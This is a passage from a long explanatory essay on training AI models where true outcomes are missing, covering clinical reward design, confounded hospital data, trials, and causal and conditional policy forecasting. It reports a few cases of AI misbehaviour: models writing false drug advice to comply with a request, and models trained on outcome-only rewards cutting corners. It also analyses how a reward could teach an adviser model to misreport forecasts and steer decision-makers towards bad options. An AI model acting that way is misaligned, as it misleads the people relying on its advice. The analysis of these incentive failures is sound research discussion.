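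Treatment prompted by an accurate warning can also distort the data used to retrain a model. If a model correctly gives 100 patients a 20% risk of death, doctors may treat them intensively enough that only five die. Retraining the model on those results will teach it that such patients have a 5% risk, and doctors who see the lower forecast may not treat them as intensively.

Caruana and colleagues' remedy was a model that people could inspect. It adds up a separate contribution from each factor, so a doctor can see the effect of asthma on a graph and remove it. This works when somebody already knows that the effect is wrong. If treatment had hidden an unfamiliar danger, the data would show the same kind of pattern, but nobody would know to remove it.

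### What happened when doctors got the missing feedback

Researchers can supply the missing outcomes in an experiment by using cases with confirmed diagnoses. Staal and colleagues randomly assigned 125 Dutch medical interns to three groups. Each intern diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from five possible answers and rating their confidence from 0 to 10. One group got no feedback, another learned whether each answer was right, and the third also got the correct diagnosis with an explanation. All the interns then diagnosed 10 new X-rays without feedback.

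| Feedback | Accuracy | Average confidence (0–10) | R squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 5.7 | 0.05 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 6.4 | 0.12 |
| With explanation | 68% | 6.4 | 0.19 |

R squared measures how closely confidence followed accuracy, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect straight line. Interns whose confidence was always 30 points too high could still score 1, so it isn't quite calibration in the sense used so far. Feedback raised R squared, but even the best group's confidence was only loosely related to its accuracy.

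If a confidence rating of 5.7 means 57%, the interns without feedback were overconfident by about eight points, and the gap between confidence and accuracy almost disappeared in the other two groups. The gap closed mainly because the interns became better at reading X-rays. Their accuracy rose by 16 to 19 points, while their confidence rose by only about six. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the interns became better at judging their own reliability. Feedback made no difference to R squared on difficult X-rays, but the test included only two of them.

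In another experiment, the cases were harder and calibration did not improve. Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, gave 69 trainee general practitioners 12 written cases and showed half of the trainees the correct diagnosis after each one. Both groups got a little over 40% right. The trainees who saw the answers became slightly less confident, but mainly when they were right: their average confidence on correct answers was 5.9 out of 9, compared with 6.5 in the other group. On wrong answers, it was 5.1 compared with 5.3. They had apparently learned that the cases were hard, but not which of their answers were likely to be wrong.

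The two sets of cases may explain much of the difference. The interns saw the same five diagnoses repeatedly, so each correction helped them read later X-rays. The trainees saw 12 different conditions, so learning that one patient had heart failure would have helped little in diagnosing another patient's rash.

Careful thought without feedback doesn't make confidence more accurate either. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019), medical students diagnosed 12 pictures of skin conditions. Some then listed the features for and against their answer and considered two alternatives, while the others did a word puzzle. The students who reflected got 50% right and the others 38%, but the groups' calibration didn't differ significantly. On the harder half of the pictures, both groups together were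 right 20% of the time but were 56% confident.

None of these experiments gave feedback on the confidence ratings. Interns did not learn, for example, how often they were right about the X-rays they had rated 8 out of 10. The language models trained only on whether their answers were right also got no feedback on their confidence.

### Training on what clinicians approve of

Because real outcomes are hard to get, many developers of medical models use clinical opinion instead. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, trained a small Gemini model to conduct a first psychiatric interview. The model talked to simulated patients, and another language model graded each conversation against a rubric, a list of things a good interviewer does. The rubric gives the model more information than a general rating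 would, because an interviewer who is pleasant but never asks about suicide loses marks.

The researchers then had psychiatrists play the same patient for the trained and untrained models in 60 scenarios. Other psychiatrists, who didn't know which model was which, rated the trained model higher in 76.7% of the pairs of transcripts. Its list of possible diagnoses was appropriate in 68% of interviews, compared with 33% for the untrained model. It also sent a median of 60 messages per interview, while the untrained model sent eight. A psychiatrist playing a part may be more willing to answer 60 messages than a patient in distress.

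The trained model still made serious errors. In 256 conversations designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, it underestimated the urgency of an acute risk in 33 (12.9%), compared with 30.5% for the untrained model. The psychiatrists judged its treatment plan both comprehensive and appropriate in only 46.7% of the interviews they rated.

Every score in the study depends on what clinicians consider good practice. The patients are invented, so nobody can find out whether the recommended drug would have helped them. A rubric can bring a model up to the profession's standard, but if the whole profession is wrong, as it was about bloodletting, a model that makes the same mistake will still get full marks.

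Approval from users is a weaker guide. In *When helpfulness backfires* (2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues asked five language models to write notes telling people to avoid a drug because of new side effects and take another one instead. The two drugs were the same medicine under its brand and generic names, and the models could match the names when asked. The GPT models still wrote the false advice every time. They mostly refused once the prompt allowed them to refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, so they had complied with the request despite having the knowledge to see it was wrong. All five models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

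Delaying the rating helped the simulated shoppers but may not help patients. Someone with a cold who demands antibiotics, gets them and recovers within a week will be pleased with the advice even in hindsight, because they can't see that they would have recovered anyway. A model trained on such ratings would learn to prescribe antibiotics to patients who ask for them.

### Training on the correct diagnosis

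A confirmed diagnosis gives a firmer signal than a rating, but it is only the end of a process in which a doctor decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, studied whether rewarding the final result teaches a model the process. They built three simulated tasks, in which a model reviews a request for more medication, assesses a patient with chest or abdominal pain, or sets the dose of a blood thinner. The model isn't told the patient's true condition. It can ask about one finding at a time, such as a particular symptom, and must then choose an action.

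The reward is the value of the chosen action for that patient, minus 0.03 for each question, so an action worth 0.90 earns 0.81 if it is chosen after three questions. Because the researchers wrote the simulator, they could calculate the best possible policy exactly. That policy averages about four questions in the pain task.

They trained MedGemma, a four-billion-parameter medical model from Google, using GRPO. With only this reward, the model learned to stop early. In one case of abdominal pain, the ideal policy asks four questions, starts emergency treatment and receives a reward of 0.83. The trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital, for a reward of 0.17.

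This shortcut can still raise the average. Emergency treatment was worth 0.75 more than admission in that case, but only one test patient in 30 was at high risk. If the extra questions helped nobody else, always asking three more would add an average of 0.025 per patient through better treatment but subtract 0.09 for the questions. The ideal policy does better because it uses each answer to decide whether to ask another question. That is harder to learn than asking less, and a single reward at the end gives the model little help.

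Murphy and Saenz therefore added credit for questions that reduce uncertainty about the patient's condition. They measured uncertainty by entropy, $H$, which is zero when one condition is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The credits for separate questions add up to the total fall in entropy, so the training reward for a dialogue with $n$ questions is

$$R = U - 0.03\,n + \lambda\,(H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}),$$

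where $U$ is the value of the action and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the credit. Suppose a question moves the odds between two conditions from 50–50 to 90–10. Entropy falls by 0.37, and with $\lambda = 0.2$ the model earns a credit of 0.07, more than twice the cost of asking. A repeated question earns nothing and still costs 0.03.

The table gives results for 60 new patients in the pain task, without the credit. A result is "near-best" if at least one of 12 attempts came within 0.03 of the ideal policy's reward.

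| Training | Average reward | Reward, high risk | Near-best, moderate risk | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Final outcome only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
| With credit for information | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |
| Asking and deciding trained separately | 0.304 | 0.158 | 74% | 5.0 |

Outcome-only training raised the average reward but worsened results for high-risk patients. The decline is the most alarming result in the table, but also the weakest evidence, because the test included only two high-risk patients. The 35 moderate-risk patients provide better evidence, and credit for information clearly helped in their cases. The model still didn't learn the full procedure, since it asked about half as many questions as the ideal policy. When asking and deciding were trained separately, the model instead asked too many questions for patients who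 had nothing serious.

The credit also needs tuning for each task. In the dosing task, the ideal policy asked three questions per test patient. The model asked 1.2 with $\lambda$ at 0.03, 2.7 at 0.1 and 4.1 at 0.2. In the medication task, the model had already learned to question patients carefully from examples of good practice. Further training raised its average reward from 0.32 to above 0.41, with or without the credit, but cut its reward on high-risk patients from about 0.20 to 0.04. The researchers used several training runs only for the pain task's main comparison, so the other results could owe more to chance.

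In another experiment relevant to the gaps in hospital records, Murphy and Saenz removed most of the high-risk patients from the example cases they gave a model. The model could still find a near-best procedure for every high-risk test patient in at least one of 12 attempts, so reinforcement learning had some good decisions to reinforce. But training with the credit didn't make up for the missing cases. Afterward, the model managed this for only 14% of the high-risk patients, although its average reward on them rose from −0.29 to 0.09 because it avoided the worst decisions more often.

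Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMed-RL*, also reward the investigation as well as the answer, but with real cases. They turned published reports of rare diseases into consultations of 20 to 30 decisions, in which an eight-billion-parameter model interviews the patient, orders tests and consults specialists. If a case includes medical images, a correct diagnosis earns

$$0.10 + 0.90\sqrt{c},$$

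where $c$ is the share of the available specialist reports that the model has obtained. A lucky guess with no reports earns 0.10, a correct answer with a quarter of them earns 0.55, and one with all of them earns 1.

The model diagnosed 37.1% of 2,500 test cases correctly, up from 24.7% before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o scored 37.9% and GPT-5 scored 54.2%. When success also required obtaining at least half of the available test findings, the trained model scored 32.5% and GPT-4o 25.7%. So the reward taught the model to investigate but not to limit itself to useful tests, because it gives credit for obtaining every report, useful or not, and unlike Murphy and Saenz's reward has no penalty for ordering a test.

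Two senior physicians reviewed 200 of the model's consultations and rated 83% of them at least four out of five for grounding the diagnosis in evidence. The sample included only consultations with a correct diagnosis, so the review can't show whether the model's reasoning looks just as convincing when the diagnosis is wrong, as it did with some models trained on human approval.

Published cases are selective too, because an illness that doctors never explained rarely appears in a case report with a reference diagnosis. The simulated hospital can return only the results that the original doctors obtained, so if they overlooked a useful test, the model can't discover that it would have helped.

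### Training on what happened to patients

Hospital records contain real outcomes for many more people. *EHR-R1* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on records from a Boston hospital and tested them on 42 tasks. In 18 of these, the models predict an event such as death or readmission. The largest model reached an average AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the next best model. In the other 24, the models predict what the hospital recorded next, such as a diagnosis, test or treatment.

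Both kinds of task have clear answers, but those answers don't show what would have happened under a different treatment. A model trained this way at the hospital in the asthma example would correctly predict that asthma patients go to intensive care and that they rarely die. Its AUROC would not show that the prediction about deaths is unsafe to use in choosing their care, because AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients under the care they received.

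Survival records raise a further problem, because many patients are still alive when data collection ends. Statisticians call these cases censored. A patient last seen alive 24 months after diagnosis lived at least that long, but nobody knows how much longer. Leaving such patients out would make the disease look deadlier than it is.

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, built a reward that uses this partial information. Their model reads the record of a patient with liver cancer, ranks the possible treatments and predicts survival in months. If the model predicts $\hat t$ months, part of its reward is

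$$e^{-|\hat t - t|/\tau} \ \text{for a death at } t, \qquad e^{-\max(0,\ t_c - \hat t)/\tau} \ \text{for a patient last seen alive at } t_c.$$

With $\tau$ set to 12 months, a prediction of 36 months earns a reward of 0.37 if the patient died at 24 months. If she was last seen alive at 24 months, predictions of 24, 36 and 60 months all earn the full reward of 1, and only predictions below 24 months earn less. The rule is sensible, but it never penalizes optimism about censored patients. It also accepts only a single number, so the model can't express uncertainty. Another part of the reward checks yes-or-no predictions of survival at one, three and five years. This kind of right-or-wrong signal left other models overconfident.

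In a test on patients from 12 Chinese hospitals, the model correctly ranked 74% of comparable pairs by survival, compared with 66–68% for standard staging systems.

The model learned to recommend treatments from a reward that measures agreement with clinical guidelines and does not include survival. On 60 cases, its first choice scored 79% against the consensus of three senior specialists, while trainee doctors scored 63%. This is evidence that the model learned the guidelines, but it does not show that patients treated on its recommendations would live longer.

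Cui and colleagues estimate that median survival would have been 51 months if patients had followed the model's recommendations, compared with 29 and 32 months under two existing guideline systems. But many patients hadn't received the treatment the model recommended, so the researchers assigned each of them the survival time of another patient who had received it. They warn that the result is subject to confounding by indication and shouldn't count as causal evidence.

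The distortion could be large. Suppose 100 patients have similar records, but surgeons can see that half are too frail for an operation. The fit patients live for 60 months on average and the frail ones for 20, whatever treatment they get. Surgeons operate only on the fit patients. This method would therefore give an estimated average survival of 60 months for a system that recommended surgery for everyone, when the true average would be 40.

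In treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the same problem arises many times per patient. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) trained programs on records of about 25,000 intensive care stays to choose doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure, every four hours for up to three days. If the only reward is whether the patient survived, as many as 18 decisions share one signal, and a patient who walked out after a week counts the same as one who left in a wheelchair after a month. Rewards based on blood tests and vital signs come sooner, but researchers have to decide how much each reading matters.

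Their alternative takes the reward from discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves. A language model scores each summary from 1, for a rapid death that treatment might have prevented, to 5, for a good recovery. A reward model then learns to give better-scoring stays a higher total reward, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as RLHF. The language model's scores agreed with clinicians' scores about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

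The new reward tracked recovery, measured by days free of organ support, more closely than the survival-only reward did (correlations of 0.48 and 0.38). But a discharge summary reflects the doctors' approval of the treatment as well as its outcome. The doctors who write it know how the case ended and may have chosen the treatment themselves, so a reasonable decision that turned out badly could look worse in the summary than it was.

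No patient was treated on the program's advice, so the researchers tested whether patients did better when their doctors' choices happened to be close to the program's. They did. The pattern for deaths was similar to the one under the survival-only reward, and the pattern for recovery was stronger. But both the program and doctors choose little treatment for milder cases, so close agreement could partly be a sign that the patient wasn't very ill. The analysis adjusts for recorded severity but can't adjust for what the doctors saw and never wrote down, so the paper treats the results as associations.

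### Trials and the Utah prescribing pilot

A randomised trial avoids the problem with these records. When treatment is assigned at random, the patients who receive it are no sicker on average than the others, so a difference in outcomes shows what the treatment did. Trials can test AI advice in the same way, but they need many patients.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' reports of whether they had got better didn't differ significantly between the groups.

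The tool may still have helped them. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so a trial needs about 23,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in poor outcomes from 4% to 3.5%. Physicians' ratings can detect an improvement with far fewer cases, but they measure whether the care looked right. Developers therefore have to choose between ratings, which may be biased, and patient outcomes, which are very noisy, much as forecasters had to choose between market prices and single outcomes.

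Regulators tend to get physicians' reviews of a model's decisions, as in a Utah pilot. Since October 2026, the state has let an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

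This review shows whether a physician approves of the system's decision. It is useful because a physician can catch a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy, or a rash that isn't acne. But acne treatments often take two or three months to work, so there is no result to see on the day of the prescription. According to Becker's, the stages depend on how many patients the system has treated, so it could treat its 500th patient before anyone knows how the first 100 fared. Rare harms may also go unseen in a small group. If one patient in 500 has a serious reaction, there is an 82% chance that none of the first 100 will.

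Following up with every patient after three months would show whether their acne had improved, but not whether the treatment caused the improvement, because acne often improves by itself. To measure the treatment's effect, the company would also need a comparison. Acne is a good condition for such a comparison because the stakes are fairly low and several treatments are often equally reasonable. When a physician would have no preference between two treatments, the system could choose one at random, and the follow-up would then show which works better.

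## Can models learn policy judgment when the alternative is never observed?

A government that raises the pension age can't observe what would have happened if the age had stayed the same, whereas a company that treats thousands of acne patients can compare two creams by giving each to a different group. If employment among people in their sixties rises by four percentage points after the reform, a forecaster who predicted the rise will score well, even though a growing economy might have produced it anyway.

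Tetlock could grade his political experts' forecasts by checking whether the events happened. Policy advice can't be graded this way because it is a claim about the difference between two outcomes, only one of which occurs.

### Plain, conditional and causal forecasts

A plain forecast gives the chance of an event, such as a recession next year. A conditional forecast, written $P(Y \mid X)$, gives the chance of a recession if the opposition wins the election. A causal forecast, written $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X))$, gives that chance if something unrelated to the economy, such as a lottery, put the opposition in power.

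The last two can differ greatly. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) imagines someone asking in 2025 whether the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy in 2026 would help the Democrats win and then continue into 2027.

To see how large the distortion can be, suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong at election time. The opposition wins 80% of elections held in a weak economy and 20% of those held in a strong one. If the economy is weak at the election, the chance of a later recession is 50% if the government stays and 45% if the opposition takes over. If the economy is strong, the chances are 10% and 5%. The opposition's policies therefore cut the risk by five percentage points in either case.

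| Chance of a recession | Opposition wins | Government stays |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecast | 37% | 18% |
| Causal forecast | 25% | 30% |

The unconditional forecast is 27.5%. All these figures are correct, but a voter who read only the conditional forecasts, 37% if the opposition wins and 18% if it loses, would conclude that the opposition doubles the risk. A model trained on the results of many such elections would learn the same two figures and be perfectly calibrated.

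Prediction markets have the same limitation. They can settle a conditional question by refunding everyone if the condition isn't met, but Astral Codex Ten points out that nobody can write settlement rules for the causal question people usually have in mind.

A forecaster can get from a conditional forecast to a causal one by splitting the question. If we ask about weak and strong economies separately, the opposition comes out five points better in each, and averaging the two results gives the causal answer. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested this approach to Alexander. Ten yes-or-no factors would create 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for an AI system. At least one company already does something similar, though no study has tested how well it works.

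Splitting works only if the list includes every important common cause and leaves out anything the election itself changes. For example, a forecaster who holds tax policy fixed removes one of the main ways the winner could affect the economy.

More data won't necessarily help. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) tested how well general-purpose models for numerical data could forecast shop sales and predict the effect of a price change. Extra data improved their sales forecasts, but it improved their estimates of the price effect only when prices didn't respond to demand. If shops raise prices when they expect to be busy, high prices and high sales occur together, and a model can forecast sales well without learning that a price rise puts customers off.

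### How a bad recommendation can score better

An adviser who knows how likely each option is to succeed may still have a reason to hide it. Suppose a minister will pick whichever of two projects the adviser says is more likely to succeed. Project A has a 60% chance of success and project B has a 10% chance. The adviser's Brier score depends only on the forecast for the chosen project, because the other project is never carried out.

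| Adviser's report | Chosen | Chance of success | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 60%, B 10% | A | 60% | 0.24 |
| A 5%, B 10% | B | 10% | 0.09 |

The lie improves the adviser's score because failure at B is easier to predict than success at A. Nobody will check the false figure for A. The adviser will also seem well calibrated, since one in ten of the projects given a 10% chance will succeed. Training a model on this reward would teach it to steer ministers towards predictable failures.

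This can happen only if the model's forecasts affect the choice. A model that learns from old decisions did not affect them, but its data still cover only the options that somebody chose, as the personnel manager's records did.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes the same problem in a decision market, where traders forecast the result of each option and a company then acts on the final forecasts. The market pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast. In the paper's example, the current forecasts put the chance of making a profit at two-thirds for an investment in solar energy and two-fifths for one in wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar has only a one-third chance.

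If she reports this honestly, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing, because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind is certain to lose money, the company invests in solar, which she knows is the worse option, and she can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999, in which bets on rejected options are cancelled. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this design doesn't make honesty the best strategy, and that no other scoring method can do so for a single expert if the decision-maker always follows a fixed rule for picking one option. Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can guarantee strict incentives for honesty only if every option has some chance of being chosen. There are rare exceptions when there is only one expert.

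Some randomness is not enough by itself. Suppose the minister picks the better-looking project 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. Honest reports then give the adviser an expected score of 0.225, while the lie still does better, at about 0.135. The minister also has to divide the score by the chance that the chosen project had of being picked:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{(\text{forecast} - \text{outcome})^2}{\text{chance of choosing that project}}.$$

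Rarer tests count for more, which exactly offsets their rarity. The expected penalty is now 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33 for honest reports and about 0.63 for the lie. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

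Encouraging honesty this way means that the minister chooses the worse project one time in ten, which lowers the average chance of success from 60% to 55%. Choosing it one time in 100 would lower that average by only half a percentage point, but would multiply the penalty on those occasions by 100. According to *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), such small probabilities make rewards highly variable and the decision-maker's worst-case losses large. A model trained this way would get most of its feedback about unpopular options from a few very noisy cases.

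Chen and colleagues also study a simpler arrangement, in which the adviser only recommends an option and is paid by the result. An adviser who earns 1 for a success can expect 0.6 from recommending A and 0.1 from recommending B, so the adviser does best by being honest, and no randomness is needed. But the minister doesn't learn how likely A is to succeed, so she can't decide whether it is worth the money. Like the doctor, a model trained this way would also have to learn from single results with nothing to compare them to.

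### Forecasts that change what they predict

A public forecast can affect the event it predicts, even when nobody asked for advice. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) defines a forecast as correct if it matches the probability of the event given that the forecast has been made. A self-defeating prophecy is a forecast that makes itself incorrect.

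Sometimes no correct forecast exists. Suppose a region has an 80% chance of a water shortage without rationing and a 20% chance with it, and the government rations water whenever the official forecast is above 60%. Any forecast above 60% is wrong because rationing lowers the chance to 20%, and any forecast of 60% or below is wrong because the chance without rationing is 80%.

Here the Brier score discourages the forecaster from giving a useful warning. The best expected score is 0.20, for a forecast of 60%, which is just low enough not to trigger rationing. A warning of 80% would prevent most shortages, but its expected score is worse, at 0.52. A model can't learn this strategy from past events, because its forecasts have no effect on them. A developer who trained a model on the results of its live public forecasts would have to watch for it.

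The forecaster can avoid the contradiction by giving two conditional forecasts, 80% without rationing and 20% with it. Both remain correct whatever the government decides. But *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that this brings back the earlier problem, because the forecaster can misreport a forecast to influence which action the government takes.

### Testing causal forecasts in a game

AI systems' success on ordinary forecasting questions may not extend to conditional ones. Alexander reports in a November 2026 essay that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions. The models seemed not to fully understand what was being asked. The experts he spoke to expect steady improvement rather than a sudden jump. They thought current systems were still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, but wouldn't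 say how the systems compared with an average smart person.

The institute is preparing a benchmark that should give a better answer within months. Several forecasting companies already offer conditional forecasts to their customers.

Causal forecasts are harder to test because the real world can't be rerun. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) therefore uses Freeciv, a free computer strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. The forecaster gets a report on a game after 60 turns, with about 300 lines of text and six maps, and gives probabilities for later events, such as whether one civilisation will have more than 25 cities by turn 240. To test causal forecasts, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and let the altered game continue.

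In pilot tests, they either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. They compared the forecasts that nine models made with and without being told about the change. Being told brought every model's forecasts closer, on average, to what happened in the altered game. The gains ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

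These gains don't require much causal understanding, since anyone told that a treasury has received 500 gold can predict that it will probably be fuller soon afterwards. In a control test with Claude Opus 4.5, a condition that changed nothing left the model's Brier score almost the same, at 0.165 compared with 0.169. With the switch to a republic, its score was 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. The model clearly responded to the content of the change, but it didn't forecast the results well.

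The pilot can't yet show how much harder causal questions are than conditional ones, because the released benchmark doesn't include conditional questions based on changes that arise naturally in play. Chance also affects each pair of games after they split. The researchers suggest replaying each position many times to score a forecast against how often an event happens instead of against a single result.

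Such a game could supply as many causal outcomes for training as a developer wanted. But a model might learn only the rules of Freeciv, whose computer-controlled opponents follow fixed scripts, unlike voters and central banks. The game is more useful for testing whether a model can distinguish the three kinds of forecast than for teaching it what a tax cut does.

### Predicting the results of experiments

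Outside games, researchers can measure causal effects with randomised experiments, as in the medical trials, and score a model's forecasts of those effects against the results.

Early tests were promising. In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate participants' responses in 70 American survey experiments, which had 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues compared GPT-4's predictions for one large experiment about emotions and gender with those of 119 human experts. The correlations with the actual results were 0.89 for GPT-4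 and 0.87 for the experts.

A high correlation means that a model ranks effects well, but not that it gets their size right. A model that predicted every effect to be three times its true size would still have a correlation of 1, and a government that trusted it could spend heavily on a policy that barely works.

Survey experiments also differ from policy, since they typically measure how people answer questions after reading something. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used language models to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments, which observe real behaviour. *The AI interviewer*, a review of this research, reports that the models were about 78% accurate. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports lower accuracy for studies on gender and for studies conducted outside the West.

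*The AI interviewer* also describes a test in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Interactions matter for policy because a government often needs to know whom a programme will help.

The best current evidence is Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026). She gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, all released in 2026. She tested each model without web access and only on papers released after its training data ended.

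She measured errors in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ. On a school test with a standard deviation of 10 marks, an error of 0.05 would be half a mark. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers.

| Forecast | Median error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.035 |
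| No effect | not reported | 0.040 |

Part of the remaining error comes from the studies themselves, which estimate each effect from a limited number of people. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83%. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so a decision-maker could use the width to see where a trial would be most worthwhile.

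General-purpose models made these causal forecasts with decent calibration, so the missing alternative doesn't rule out skill at this kind of question. But Vivalt had no human experts answer the same questions, and the benchmarks in the table are low enough that an economist who had read the plans could probably beat them too.

### Reproducing outcomes without learning effects

The obvious way to train a model on experiments is to reward it for predicting what each participant did, since one trial then supplies thousands of examples. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, using two trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana.

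They first trained four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys. In the Swedish trial, a payment of 200 kronor had raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants used for testing. The four models predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

The researchers also trained the original models on a pilot made up of a fifth of the trial's participants. These versions predicted vaccination rates well and could partly tell which Swedes would get vaccinated. But in the pilot the payment happened to raise vaccination by only 1.6 points, and the models predicted an effect of 1.6 to 2.8 points. Across all five Swedish treatments, their typical error was 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 for forecasting that no treatment would have any effect.

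The trials were too small to prove that the models had learned nothing, since chance alone could produce errors of this size. But the scoring helps explain the failure. Batistoni and colleagues point out that an effect of five points changes the Brier score by only about 0.002. Learning who is keen on vaccines improved the score by far more. Rewarding a model for predicting individuals therefore strongly encourages it to learn about people's attitudes but gives it almost no incentive to learn what the payment does.

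Rewarding a model for estimating the effect accurately, which is what Vivalt scored, would give it the right incentive. Her models were also much larger and newer than those in the other study, so we can't tell from the two studies how much of the difference in results comes from how each posed the question.

### Which policies get tested

Few such rewards are available. Vivalt found 100 candidate studies from 2026 and could use 36. Many of the 1,459 questions come from the same study, so they contain much less information than questions from separate trials would. By comparison, Chandak and colleagues had more than 50,000 news questions for training. Older trials could add thousands of results, but a model may already have read about them.

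Tested policies are also a biased sample. Researchers seldom spend years on an idea they expect to fail, and few of the effects Vivalt collected were harmful. Suppose 40 of 100 proposed policies would improve some outcome by 0.1 standard deviations and the other 60 would have no effect. If researchers test 30 of the useful ones and 10 of the useless ones, the average effect is 0.075 in the trials but 0.04 across all 100 proposals. A model trained on the trials would be too optimistic about the untested policies, and its scores on new trials wouldn't reveal this bias.

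The trials also tend to cover policies that researchers can apply to some people and not others, and that show results within a few years, such as cash payments and reminder letters. An interest rate, by contrast, applies to a whole country at once, and the effects of a pension reform may take 30 years to appear.

Even a policy that has been tested can work differently on a national scale. Suppose that in a trial of job coaching, 100 more people in every 1,000 get work. If 80 of those jobs would otherwise have gone to people outside the trial, coaching everyone would add far fewer jobs than the trial result suggests. A model could predict that result perfectly and still give a minister the wrong advice about the national programme.

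Governments could create more cases in which both alternatives are observed by choosing at random where to introduce a policy first. If a ministry randomly picks 20 of 40 districts to get a new school curriculum early, it can score forecasts for both groups. An adviser has nothing to gain by misreporting either forecast, because the forecasts don't influence the draw. Comparing the groups also shows what the curriculum did. A government could decide at random whether to leave a currency union too, but it would see only one result and have no similar country for comparison.

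## Does judgment learned on checkable questions carry over to uncheckable ones?

A country can leave a currency union only once, so a model advising on that decision has to rely on judgment it learned from other questions. The same is true of most advice about pensions, alliances or careers. The quality of such advice depends on transfer, the extent to which skill learned in one field, or over one time span, works in another.

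There are good reasons to expect some transfer. Some habits are useful for forecasting elections and epidemics alike, such as starting from how often similar events have happened, looking for evidence on both sides and averaging several estimates. Volunteers in the IARPA tournament learned such habits in a short course and then did better on questions about many countries. A language model also uses the same parameters for every field, so training that makes it more cautious about weak evidence in football could have the same effect in economics.

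The research on people is less encouraging. Kahneman and Klein found that expertise is patchy even within a profession, and the calibration that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff taught carried over to some tasks but not others. A model may also learn about the questions instead of the world. Suppose 65% of the yes-or-no questions in a training set resolve "no", because people like to ask about dramatic events that don't happen. A model that gives a 35% chance of "yes" whenever it has little evidence will be well calibrated on new questions from the same source. But it will give 35% both when asked whether a pension reform will still be in force in 30 years and when asked whether parliament will have repealed it by then, although the two probabilities should add up to about 100%.

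### Training in one field and testing in another

Researchers can only test whether judgment carries over from one checkable field to another, because every transfer study has to score answers in both fields. Even these tests have had mixed results.

*CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence on mathematics problems, then tested them on science, trivia and obscure facts. They were better calibrated on the new subjects than models trained with most competing methods, but their confidence still didn't match their accuracy. RLCR, which adds a Brier score to the reward, also left a large calibration error outside its training data. Training on news questions, though, made one eight-billion-parameter forecaster better calibrated on general tests of facts and science.

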